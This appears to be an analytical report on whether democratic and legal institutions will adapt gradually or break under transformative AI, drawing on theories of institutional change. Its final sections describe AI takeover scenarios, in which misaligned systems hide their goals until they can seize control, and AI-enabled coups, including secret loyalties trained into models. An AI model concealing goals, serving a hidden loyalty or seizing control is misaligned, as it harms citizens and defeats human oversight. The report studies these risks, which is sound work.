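# Will existing institutions bend or break when adapting to transformative AI?

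## What it means for an institution to bend or break

An institution is a lasting set of rules and practices, formal or informal, that shapes how people act. Courts, elections and tax codes are institutions, and so is the unwritten custom that losing candidates concede. Most of them developed when people did all the work of governing, including drafting laws, judging cases, collecting taxes and voting governments out. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of such work. Researchers disagree about whether democratic and legal institutions can adapt to much stronger AI systems through small steps, as they often have adapted before, or whether people could lose power before small steps have any effect.

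### How institutions carry their past

That idea of an institution belongs to historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by the conflicts that made them and how they develop over time. As Hall and Taylor (1996) show in *Political Science and the Three New Institutionalisms*, the idea is broad enough to cover the rules of a constitution, the standard procedures of a bureaucracy and the conventions between banks and firms. The school pays close attention to power, because rules give some groups more access to decisions than others. Hall and Taylor cite, for example, Ellen Immergut's study of health-care reform, in which physicians' willingness to compromise depended on whether they expected to win an appeal beyond the legislature.

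Hall and Taylor also describe two explanations of why institutions last, and historical institutionalists use both. One is calculation, where each person keeps to a rule because breaking it would leave them worse off. The other is habit, where people take some rules so much for granted that they never consider an alternative. AI could quickly upset the calculation, for instance by letting a ruler replace officials who refuse an order. If the habit still lasted for years, the institution would look sound from outside during that time.

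Path dependence, the school's best-known idea, can loosely mean that earlier events affect later ones, which hardly anyone would deny. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a stricter sense, in which each step down a path makes it harder to leave. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. By the hundredth draw, one more ball changes the chance by less than a percentage point. The mix settles at a proportion that nobody could have predicted and that depends mostly on the early draws. In a real process of this kind, people can get stuck with an arrangement that serves them worse than one they passed over.

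Chance plays a smaller role in politics than in the economist W. Brian Arthur's imagined island, where drivers' random choices eventually settle which side of the road everyone uses. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) argues that rulers usually made that choice. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the practice across much of Europe.

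Capoccia and Kelemen study critical junctures, short periods in which the usual limits on change relax and choices have lasting effects. For them, a juncture is critical for a particular institution, so an upheaval that remakes a country's parties may leave its courts unchanged. The period only has to be short relative to its effects, so a decade can count if the effects last a century. A juncture also doesn't have to end in change. They include near misses, such as the European democracies between the world wars whose leaders made decisions that helped avert a breakdown.

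They also distinguish a critical juncture, a brief period in which choices matter unusually much, from a tipping point, where a cause builds up for years and finally crosses a threshold. Change at a tipping point may be just as sudden. With AI, citizens might lose power through a few decisions in one tense month, or through ten years of delegating to machines, which nobody thought important at the time. Emergency safeguards might help in the first case but would come too late in the second.

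### How large a change

Transformative AI is AI that changes economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky gave more concrete conditions, any one of which would probably suffice:

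- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size.
- AI that could do the jobs making up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centered on AI that drives such a transition itself.

None of these conditions requires a machine that resembles a human mind or matches people at everything. The condition about surveillance and weapons is the most directly relevant to institutions, because governments use both to make people obey.

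Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that readers often take the term too lightly, as if it meant the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than that caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects, however, that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

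Definitions of transformative AI also differ on speed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to Karnofsky a definition in which a transition of the same size happens "over a much shorter time period", but his 2016 definition does not contain those words. If the definition includes speed, anyone who asks whether institutions can keep up has already assumed part of the argument that they cannot. It is clearer to define transformative AI by the size of the change and treat its speed as an open question.

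### Form and function

An institution's form is its rules, offices and procedures. Its function is what it enables people to do. In many countries, for example, parliament can remove the government by a vote of no confidence, which gives voters a way to remove it through parliament. The form and function of this arrangement can each change or stay the same independently of the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

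| | Parliament can still remove a government | Parliament can no longer remove a government |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules kept** | Members dismiss ministers under the old procedure, perhaps with new working practices around it. | The no-confidence rule is still on the books, but no majority could make it stick. |
| **Rules changed** | A new constitution replaces the chamber with another that can also dismiss ministers. | A decree abolishes the no-confidence vote or closes the chamber. |

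In this report, an institution bends if it changes its rules or practices but still performs the function in question. It breaks if it loses that function, either openly, by being overthrown or bypassed, or while keeping its formal structure. An institution may also do neither, as when a parliament changes nothing and keeps its power.

A break is hardest to detect when the institution's formal rules stay intact, because the function is a power that can go unused for years. A parliament keeps its power over the government only if a majority could remove a government it wanted out. Past votes are poor evidence of this, since many governments never lose a confidence vote. Without any change to the rules, members might come to fear arrest, or ministers might ignore the result of a vote because they alone control the software that runs the police and the tax office.

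Germany came close to this in 1933. On March 7, Hitler presented his cabinet with a plan to move lawmaking from the Reichstag, the elected chamber, to the government, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*. The plan needed a two-thirds majority. Even with the Communist deputies illegally excluded, his coalition was 31 votes short, so it bargained for the support of the Center Party. The Enabling Act, dated March 24, let the government make laws that departed from the constitution provided they did not "affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat", the chamber of the German states, in the translation in United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Hitler had assured the deputies that the law did not amount to abolishing the Reichstag, a claim that German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act* marks as false.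 By July the Nazis were the only legal party. The Reichstag carried on as a rubber stamp, and the act, due to lapse after four years, was renewed twice and stayed in force until 1945, according to the Wikipedia article *Enabling Act of 1933*.

The case does not fit neatly into one cell of the table, because the act openly changed how Germany made its laws. But an observer who checked only whether the Reichstag still existed would have recorded continuity.

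Observers can just as easily mistake a change in formal rules for a collapse. If a country abolishes its parliament and elects a new assembly with the same power over ministers, it has formally replaced the institution, but citizens have lost nothing that the definition covers. The speed of change is also a poor guide to whether an institution has broken. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond continuity*, collected studies of rich economies that were transformed by an accumulation of small changes. Their introduction objects that scholars tended to record such changes as minor adjustments. Guardiancich (2009), in *Institutional Survival and Return*, examined a case they had left open, in which change is abrupt but alters little.

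Capoccia points out in *When do institutions “bite”?* that whether a change counts as transformative depends on what one takes the institution's inner logic to be, and scholars often disagree about that. The same problem arises in judging whether an institution has bent or broken. A parliament, for example, passes budgets, questions ministers and represents regions, and it may keep some of these functions while losing others. Anyone who claims that an institution has broken therefore needs to name the function they are judging it by, preferably before looking at the evidence.

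A break can also be beneficial. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes England after plague killed 30% to 50% of its population. The Statute of Laborers of 1351 was meant to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs, but enforcement failed, wages rose and people moved. Serfdom remained the law in many places, but in England and Western Europe it had lost most of its hold. The institution had broken in practice while surviving in law, and the people it used to bind were better off.

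### The dispute

Those who expect institutions to bend think small steps will add up in time. Lawmakers and officials can add rules, reuse them, leave them alone while circumstances change, or replace them. Capoccia finds the case for deep but gradual change convincing, though he adds that scholars have documented abrupt change just as well. The American record offers some encouragement. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, describe how industrialization concentrated economic power in trusts and political machines that the old agrarian republic could not check. Reformers kept the republic but added antitrust enforcement, independent agencies, a professional civil service and the direct election of senators. The R Street essay allows that if AI resembles the first industrial revolution or the digital one, limited regulation, strong universities,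 markets and the rule of law may be enough.

Abrupt disempowerment, by contrast, would be a loss of power by citizens, to AI systems or to the few people who control them, too fast for ordinary lawmaking and courts to respond. Institutions may have too little time to adapt. According to Weyl and colleagues, adapting to industrialization, electrification and the internet took decades of deliberate investment in each case. Capoccia traces gradual change to people who ignore or reinterpret the rules as written, and to groups that shift their support from one arrangement to another. Both can change institutions only while rulers need those people's cooperation. If AI systems did the enforcing and most of the work, people would lose that leverage, and extra time would not restore it. Some writers expect the same result from gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces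 the people whose work and cooperation institutions depend on.

The R Street essay takes a middle position. It describes a transformation that happens within one lifetime and quickly sweeps existing systems away, but still leaves policymakers plenty to do. Much therefore depends on how fast AI takes over the tasks that give people leverage, and on how fast institutions can act under pressure. The Reichstag took only seventeen days to give up its power, so legislatures can act quickly, but in that case speed did not protect anyone.

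Events in 2026 show how quickly AI and access to it can change. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable systems. Weyl and colleagues report that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. Access returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's...* (Lawfare, October 2026). In September Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, and a major statute often takes longer than those six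 months to pass.

Weyl and colleagues take the June order as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it can adapt. The order also supports a more hopeful reading, because officials found a legal power they already had and used it immediately. A laboratory's figures do not measure change in the wider economy. Weyl and colleagues themselves cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who found that general-purpose technologies create broad value only after heavy investment in new skills and ways of working. Such a delay would give institutions some time, though perhaps less where a government can use AI without waiting for the rest of the economy.

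### What could settle it

No country has yet been through a change of this size caused by AI, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models, which derive conclusions from stated assumptions, can show that certain forces are enough to produce a loss of power. They can also show which assumption the result depends on, but not whether that assumption is true. In experiments with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, researchers can change one rule, hold the others fixed and observe the effect. However, a simulated parliament lacks pressures that real ones face, such as an army outside it and voters who have rent to pay.

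History has examples of institutions that bent and institutions that broke. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing each decision in a crisis and the options the decision-makers had, and warn that leaving out near misses biases the findings. Data on many countries reduce this bias by including institutions that survived, and can show which conditions tend to accompany breakdown. But no ruler in the historical data could replace clerks and soldiers with software. The only direct evidence on AI is how American, European and other institutions have responded to it up to December 2026. That record can show whether lawmakers and courts acted, how quickly and by what means. Most of the rules are too new for anyone to know how they will hold up against stronger AI systems.

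## How institutions change gradually: layering, conversion, drift and displacement

The British Labour Party began in 1900 aiming to abolish the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, whose members inherited their seats. It had several chances over the following century but took none. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe the smaller reforms that governments made instead. A Liberal government limited the chamber's powers in 1911. A Conservative government added life peerages in 1958, which brought in members who could not pass on their seats. Around 2000 a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members. By 2006, according to an article in *The Economist* that Mahoney and Thelen cite, the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

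The Lords bent as a chamber that reviews legislation but broke as a way for hereditary landowners to control it. Labour had wanted roughly that loss of control in 1900. About ninety years passed between the first step and the last.

### Change without an outside shock

Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) write in *Drift and conversion* that, until recently, scholars who studied institutions generally treated them as fixed. Mahoney and Thelen find versions of this problem in all three main schools. Sociologists explained stability by habit, so they often needed outsiders with unfamiliar ideas to explain change. Rational-choice scholars treated an institution as an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to act differently given what everyone else is doing, so the cause of change has to come from outside. Avner Greif and David Laitin tried to solve this by letting an institution gradually alter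 the conditions that sustain it, but their framework gives no clear way to tell in advance which conditions those will be. Historical institutionalists relied on critical junctures, and so tended to describe change as the breakdown of one arrangement and its replacement by another.

Public policy scholars had a similar model, punctuated equilibrium, in which long stable periods end in sudden bursts of change. Béland and Powell (2016), in *Continuity and Change in Social Policy*, repeat a comparison with a spinning top, which stays in one place until someone's foot knocks it to another. The House of Lords, by contrast, changed a great deal through several smaller reforms.

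Mahoney and Thelen look for the source of change inside institutions, beginning with power. Rules distribute money, offices and influence unequally, so someone usually wants to change them, and the people who benefit have to keep working to preserve them. In Dan Slater's study of Indonesia, Suharto sustained his long rule by assembling coalitions with different partners at different times. But this maneuvering left the organizations he co-opted less able to use force on their own, which prepared the way for the regime's later collapse.

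Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change to start with compliance, in the gap between a rule's text and what people do with it. Even a precise rule leaves some gap, because its writers could not foresee every situation and relied on shared understandings that they never wrote down. Someone has to decide what the rule means in each case, and that person is often not the one who wrote it.

The history of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, shows how much enforcement and interpretation can change a rule. Congress created the agency in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The provision nearly failed, and the compromise that passed was more or less deliberately weak. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Drawing on research by Robert Lieberman, Mahoney and Thelen conclude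 that this turned a weak rule into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

### The four modes

Streeck and Thelen listed five modes of gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen kept four and dropped exhaustion, in which an institution slowly withers away.

**Layering** means adding new rules on top of or beside existing ones, as the European Union did when it added the AI Act to its product-safety law. Even a small addition can change the existing institution. School vouchers, for example, may gradually undermine neighborhood schools and their local funding, even if the government otherwise leaves those schools alone. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary supplementary pensions, which conservatives hope will gradually shift the balance away from the public system.

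**Conversion** means using an existing rule for a new purpose without rewriting it, as US officials did when they applied export controls to AI models. The commerce clause of the US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade with foreign nations and among the states. Congress relied on it for new labor rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s. From the 1990s, the Supreme Court under William Rehnquist used the same clause to limit what Congress could legislate on.

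**Drift** happens when changing circumstances alter what a rule does and nobody updates it. As people in Japan moved to the cities, the Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats to match, which helped it stay dominant. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) describes how a little-noticed clause in a 1974 US law on employee benefits exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Firms rushed to set up such plans, which let them stop sharing medical risks with other firms. The clause later hindered states that tried to extend health coverage. By then, employers needed only to keep Congress from revising it, which they did fairly easily.

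**Displacement** replaces existing rules with new ones. This can happen quickly, as in revolutions, or slowly, as in China and Cuba, where market institutions emerged in competition with state control and more and more people switched to them.

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish the four modes by asking whether old rules are removed, whether people neglect them, whether their effect changes, and whether new rules are introduced. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, while layering adds new rules and keeps the old. In drift and conversion, the rules stay the same but their effect changes. Drift happens when people neglect a rule as circumstances change, and conversion happens when someone actively redirects it.

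Their table marks layering as leaving the effect of the old rules unchanged, but they define layering as a process that changes how the original rules shape behavior, and the voucher example depends on that change. Anyone using the table to classify a new AI law should therefore also check what has happened to the older law it was added to.

### Which mode to expect

Mahoney and Thelen also try to predict which mode will occur from two conditions. The first is whether defenders of the existing rules can block change, either because one defender is powerful or because the political system has many veto points, places where someone can stop a proposal. This has to be judged separately for each institution, because an independent central bank may be able to block a change in financial rules but not one in welfare. The second is how much discretion officials and judges have in interpreting and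 enforcing a rule. An official who administers unemployment benefits, for instance, has to decide what counts as "actively seeking work."

They adapted this scheme from Hacker, whose own version leads to different predictions.

| Mode | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | Strong vetoes, low discretion | Weak vetoes, low discretion |
| Drift | Strong vetoes, high discretion | Strong vetoes, low discretion |
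| Displacement (Hacker's "revision") | Weak vetoes, low discretion | Weak vetoes, high discretion |
| Conversion | Weak vetoes, high discretion | Strong vetoes, high discretion |

Mahoney and Thelen argue that people use layering when they can neither remove a rule nor reinterpret it. Defenders with strong vetoes can protect the original rule but often cannot prevent additions. Drift also suits settings with strong vetoes, because a veto cannot make anyone maintain a rule. If enforcement is also discretionary, the rule can lose its effect without a vote. For example, workplace safety in the United States has varied enormously between presidents, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced the same laws.

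When no one is in a good position to veto changes to a rule, its opponents can act more directly. They have to replace the rule if it leaves little room for interpretation, but otherwise they can avoid that fight and use the existing rule for their own purposes.

In Hacker's account, someone who dislikes a policy weighs how easily they could get what they want within it against how hard it would be to replace. If many actors can block a new law but the old one leaves officials or firms plenty of discretion, working within it is the sensible choice, so he expects conversion. Layering requires a new law, so he expects it where the legislature can pass one. He expects drift where people can neither redirect the policy nor replace it.

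The employment commission is a useful test. American politics has many veto points, and the officials and judges who applied the 1964 act had wide discretion. Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts drift under those conditions, but the outcome looks much more like conversion, as Hacker's scheme predicts. A possible defense is that Mahoney and Thelen count vetoes over how a rule is applied as well as vetoes over its text. Senators could block a bill but not a judge's broad reading of the act, so by that measure the vetoes were weak. But this makes the prediction harder to use, since someone has to find out beforehand who could block each possible reinterpretation.

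The two schemes make different predictions for a country with a gridlocked legislature, rapid change in AI, and officials who have wide discretion. One predicts that old laws will lose their effect through neglect, and the other that officials will find new uses for them.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define drift. Mahoney and Thelen include lax enforcement. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, reserve the term for cases where rules stay formally fixed while circumstances change, and concede that in practice drift often overlaps with conversion.

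### Who brings change about

Mahoney and Thelen link each mode of change to a typical role, defined by whether the person or group playing it wants to preserve the institution and whether that person or group follows its rules. The same group can play one role in the courts and another in parliament.

Insurrectionaries want to get rid of an institution and openly defy it. They prefer rapid displacement but will accept slow displacement. Subversives want the same result but follow the rules while they wait, and often add new arrangements at the institution's edges. Tulia Falleti found them in Brazil under military rule, where supporters of municipal health care worked their way into the existing system and built a decentralized one inside it. Their work became visible only with the transition to democracy.

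Symbionts depend on an institution that others made, and they want it to survive even though they exploit or break its rules. Parasitic symbionts defeat the institution's purpose for private gain, and Mahoney and Thelen connect them with drift for this reason. Mutualistic symbionts may break the letter of a rule, but they support its purpose and bring the institution new allies. In the late nineteenth century, German unions opposed training inside firms, but once many of their members had qualified that way, the unions wanted to keep the system and control it.

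Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers, typically through conversion. In 1982 France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up their own forms of worker representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them.

Opportunists usually help preserve existing institutions, because using the rules is easier than fighting them. They switch sides when change begins to look likely, and insurrectionaries usually need their support to win. Mahoney and Thelen cite Timur Kuran's work on Eastern Europe in 1989, where citizens revealed very different preferences once they saw that enough others wanted the regimes gone. An institution that looks secure because opportunists tolerate it can therefore lose their support within weeks.

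### Gradual change that does harm

The theory doesn't imply that gradual change is good for the people who live with it. In Kenya the colonial administration introduced land titles for European settlers in the early 1900s and later extended them to Africans, and the government after independence embraced them. Ato Onoma describes how con men then exploited people's trust in documents to sell them fake titles. Politicians could have suppressed this trade but instead adopted its methods, offering to protect property in exchange for political support. By 2004 title registration had fallen into disrepute. Kenya still had land titles, but the institution had broken because they no longer reliably secured anyone's land.

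Hacker finds a milder version in the United States. Most social programs survived the conservative attacks of the 1980s and 1990s, and scholars took this as evidence of resilience. Meanwhile, jobs became less secure, divorce became more common, and families increasingly depended on two incomes, so the programs covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Opponents could push policy in their direction just by blocking updates, and Hacker shows that they often did this deliberately.

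People who lose from drift sometimes fight back. Galvin and Hacker followed four American policies that drifted: labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. In each case, the policy's original supporters had to adapt, and new groups formed around the problems drift had created. Because the old law was still in force, both had to work around it, which caused new complications. Congress eventually passed major revisions in health care and welfare but not in labor law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker chose the cases to include both outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often drift ends in reform, but they do show that it doesn't always, even after decades.

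Legislators can guard against some drift by writing automatic updates into a law, such as by tying a benefit to inflation. This works when they know which quantity will change. It would be much harder to write a clause that anticipates how AI might change, for example, the meaning of "employee."

### Objections to the theory

Béland and Powell repeat Daniel Béland's complaint that terms such as layering and drift often describe an episode without explaining it. They also cite Menno Fenger and colleagues, who doubt that Mahoney and Thelen's framework is a theory, because it does so little to predict how much gradual change will occur. In *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2017) reviewed the peer-reviewed empirical studies that used the theory between 2005 and 2015 and found considerable support for three common criticisms: its concepts are unclear, its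 picture of the actors is too static, and it has little analytical power. Scholars who tried to fix the theory by stretching its concepts or inventing new ones made these problems worse.

The conflicting predictions about the employment commission fit this criticism. So does Peng's study of Japanese immigration policy, which Béland and Powell summarize. Both of Hacker's barriers were low, so his scheme predicts quick revision, but policy changed slowly. Peng attributes this to a widespread public belief in Japan's ethnic and cultural homogeneity. Neither scheme includes such beliefs, and Béland has made that a separate criticism of Mahoney and Thelen.

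Mahoney and Thelen accept that their propositions can only be tested by applying them to actual cases. Observers can also use the four terms without the predictions, as a reminder to look at enforcement and circumstances when a statute has not changed. Drift is still difficult to establish. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) point out that the concept requires strong evidence because it is built around inaction that is hard to see. To attribute an outcome to drift, a researcher has to argue about what an updated policy would have done.

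Capoccia objects that if social pressure from below can reshape institutions as easily as the theory suggests, it is unclear what institutions contribute. He identifies two ways institutions resist this pressure.

Institutions resist reinterpretation when many connected laws use the same categories. After 1949, West Germany's constitution, its statutes on parties and public employment, and the rulings of its Constitutional Court all distinguished legitimate politics from threats to the "liberal-democratic fundamental order." That basic distinction survived a bitter controversy over the vetting of civil servants in the 1970s and an attempt to ban a far-right party, begun in 2001, that failed because the police had many informants among the party's leaders. Capoccia argues that judges and officials care about their reputations and lose standing if they depart from a distinction the public has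 absorbed. He adds that the consistent use of categories across laws is easier to measure than discretion. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh, for example, count how many of nine policy areas, such as the census and marriage law, use ethnic categories.

Incumbents can also resist reform by delaying it until public attention fades. In the 2000s, French politicians responded to several executive pay scandals by calling for regulation, then repeatedly left the matter to industry committees. By the time a committee reported, few people were still following the issue, and executives avoided any substantial compulsory limits. In the 1990s, the Dutch government negotiated with managers' associations over shareholder rights for two years. By the end, press interest had waned, and lobbying kept even the resulting compromise from becoming law.

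Capoccia presents these mechanisms as an addition to the theory, and he admits that strategic delay partly resembles drift. The mechanisms could help or hurt citizens in an age of AI. German officials who wanted to use surveillance software against a lawful opposition party would be constrained by the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate politics, which Germans wrote into law after the Reichstag had given up its power in 1933. But the same rigidity can block useful reform, as it did in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, when a settled distinction between the "deserving" and "undeserving" poor helped defeat a guaranteed annual income.

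Defenders of critical junctures also reply that the large changes still come in short periods. The evidence varies even within a country. Béland and Powell report Tomasz Inglot's research on Poland since the 1990s, where pensions largely stayed on their old path while family policy changed fundamentally. Mahoney and Thelen accept that displacement can be sudden and that insurrectionaries may lead a critical juncture, but they argue that scholars have been too quick to attribute change to a shock. Kenyan officials, for example, blamed the decline of land titles on the return of multiparty politics in 1991. Onoma found that the High Court had canceled hundreds of titles before the government announced that change, and that similar frauds dated from the 1970s, so a study that began in 1991 would have missed the cause.

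### Time, officials and bargaining power

Mahoney and Thelen built their theory on cases with three features that AI could alter. Their explanations depend on these features, though they do not list them as assumptions.

Gradual change partly depends on time. The House of Lords took most of a century to change, and Brazil's health reformers worked under a dictatorship that lasted two decades. Small steps can also be quick, and Béland and Powell describe a classification that treats the size and speed of policy steps separately and includes many that are both small and fast. But people still need time to notice what a step has done, find allies and respond. Galvin and Hacker expect the effects of drift to emerge gradually and largely out of sight, with pressure for an update growing as the harm does. If circumstances change faster but the legislature doesn't act faster, policy will be further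 out of date by the time that pressure has built up.

The theory also relies on human officials. Conversion requires someone who can reinterpret a rule, and the drift that Mahoney and Thelen describe requires someone who can decline to enforce it. Software that applies a rule moves this discretion from thousands of officials to the much smaller number of people who configure the system.

Governments already have rules that need few human decisions. Hacker observes that public pensions, with their detailed formulas, "virtually run themselves" once in place. Kent Weaver, in research that Béland and Powell introduce, studied automatic pension cuts in Canada, Sweden and Germany, which take effect when economic or demographic conditions are bad, without politicians acting. Some of these mechanisms have lasted better than others, because voters press politicians to step in when the cuts arrive.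 Pensions stayed political despite automation, but these were democracies where voters could still apply that pressure.

Capoccia notes a related assumption, that rulers can enforce their formal rules. Most of the theory's cases come from rich democracies, where this is broadly true, though never completely. AI could make enforcement much more complete. That might close the loopholes that Kenya's con men used. But the same enforcement could equally have kept the 1964 act from being transformed, if whoever controlled the enforcement system had wanted the law to stay weak.

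Finally, the people who lose under an institution must keep some power to bargain. Mahoney and Thelen note that everyone belongs to several institutions at once, so people who are weak in one can use their strength in another. A group with few seats in parliament may still be able to strike or sue. Capoccia says that losers in politics hardly ever disappear, so their survival cannot explain why they succeed in one place and fail in another. Their success depends instead on whether the institution lets them organize.

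If AI replaced people in firms, armies and government offices over the same period, those who lost out in one institution would have fewer others to draw on for leverage. Mahoney and Thelen argue that shared disadvantage across several institutions can unite people and turn them into insurrectionaries. But in their examples, the challengers who succeeded still had some leverage, such as access to the courts in the United States or a foothold in local government in Brazil. If citizens lost all such leverage, only rulers could still change institutions in small steps.

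## Arguments that AI will change things too fast for institutions to adapt

To change gradually, institutions need time, officials with some discretion, and people who can still bargain after they lose. AI could remove any of these. It might advance faster than laws can follow, AI systems might take control themselves, or a few people might use AI to take control. Writers often make these arguments together, but they depend on different facts, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

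### The speed argument

Four years ago AI models struggled to produce a single working line of code, and they now write most of what the leading AI developers use. Congress can take several years to act on anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects that one or two more years of progress at this rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." The argument can be set out as follows:

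1. AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI, which will compress years of progress into months.
2. Society will change almost as fast as the technology does in the laboratory.
3. Legislatures and courts take years to make a major rule and put it into practice.
4. Small steps cannot keep up with a change that is over before the first step takes effect.
5. Incremental adaptation is therefore impossible.

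*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives a rough estimate of how much AI progress could speed up once AI can do all AI research. Better software, as opposed to more computing power, has driven about half of AI progress in the last five years, and software might then improve ten times as fast. If hardware kept improving at its old pace, overall progress would be about five and a half times as fast, and five years' worth would take about eleven months. The presentation lists several bottlenecks that might prevent this, such as slow and expensive experiments, but considers none of them decisive. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, progress, though continuous, also accelerates sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research.

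The speed argument attacks the theory's assumption about time, since people could not notice and answer one change before the next arrived.

The weakest premise is that society changes as fast as AI improves in the laboratory, because slow institutions also slow the change itself. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation. Amodei worries that this will hold back AI's medical benefits, but it also means that AI cannot transform medicine in a few months without regulators' consent. Regulation only slows change this way where somebody needs permission, and a laboratory usually doesn't need permission to use its models to build better ones.

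The claim that institutions need years to adapt is also exaggerated. Major statutes do take years, but conversion can be much faster, as the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Officials could act that quickly because an old law happened to fit.

Amodei still sees value in small steps. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wants mandatory testing by outside experts, modeled on aircraft regulation, and says stricter rules may be needed later. Adding rules in stages like this is an example of layering. He complains that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, which is a reason to take the steps sooner.

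### The argument from AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of a society against the wishes of its people, including those who built the systems.

1. Developers may soon build AI systems that can defeat any human attempt to stop them.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such systems pursue the goals people intended, or how to detect reliably when they don't.
3. A system with other goals would have a reason to hide them until it could take control.
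4. It could then do so before any court or legislature acted.
5. People would have no power left with which to adapt their institutions.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers who expect AI to change society slowly agree with writers who expect rapid change that alignment, training AI to behave as people intend, is unsolved. They also agree that on the current path AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests miss.

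There is less agreement about whether such systems could win. In September 2026 Amodei wrote about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes his worry that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet "with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. Amodei puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe, but a government that had lost its networks would still have soldiers, courts and paper records. Lasting control over people would require further steps, such as taking control of weapons or of the officials who command them. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the system gains lasting control largely by winning the government's trust.

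Mahoney and Thelen implicitly assume that everyone who makes, bends or defies the rules is human and depends on other humans. According to the takeover argument, AI could make that assumption false. Capoccia observes that losers in politics hardly ever disappear, but this would no longer help after a takeover, because all people would lose at once to an AI that did not need their work.

Institutions could not adapt incrementally after a successful AI takeover, almost by definition. Before one, companies can tighten security, auditors can test models, and governments can restrict what AI systems control, all in small steps. But incremental change relies on learning from mistakes that people can survive, such as the Hugging Face attack. If an AI system were successfully hiding its goals, people might not get another survivable mistake to learn from.

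This argument does not depend on fast progress either. AI could improve slowly for thirty years and still become able to seize control in a week. That would be a tipping point in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, so evidence that AI spreads slowly does not rule out a sudden takeover.

### The argument from AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Armies need soldiers, and governments need civil servants. Refusal by such people has stopped coups before. The argument then runs:

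1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or keeps it illegally, needs many people to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, and leaders know it.
3. AI could do the work of enough soldiers and officials, and obey whoever controls it.
4. A small group, or one person, could then seize power without that cooperation.
5. Courts and legislatures could not respond, because they rely on the same soldiers and officials to carry out their decisions.

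*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters of a coup, and argues that established democracies are also at risk. It describes three routes. Plotters could subvert an existing army that uses AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into a system during development, so that it appeared to serve the state until the person it was loyal to gave an order.

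According to the coup argument, the assumptions about discretion and bargaining power would fail with a fully automated army, because it would remove both. Writing about drones, Amodei argues that trained humans are more likely than machines to object to an unlawful order.

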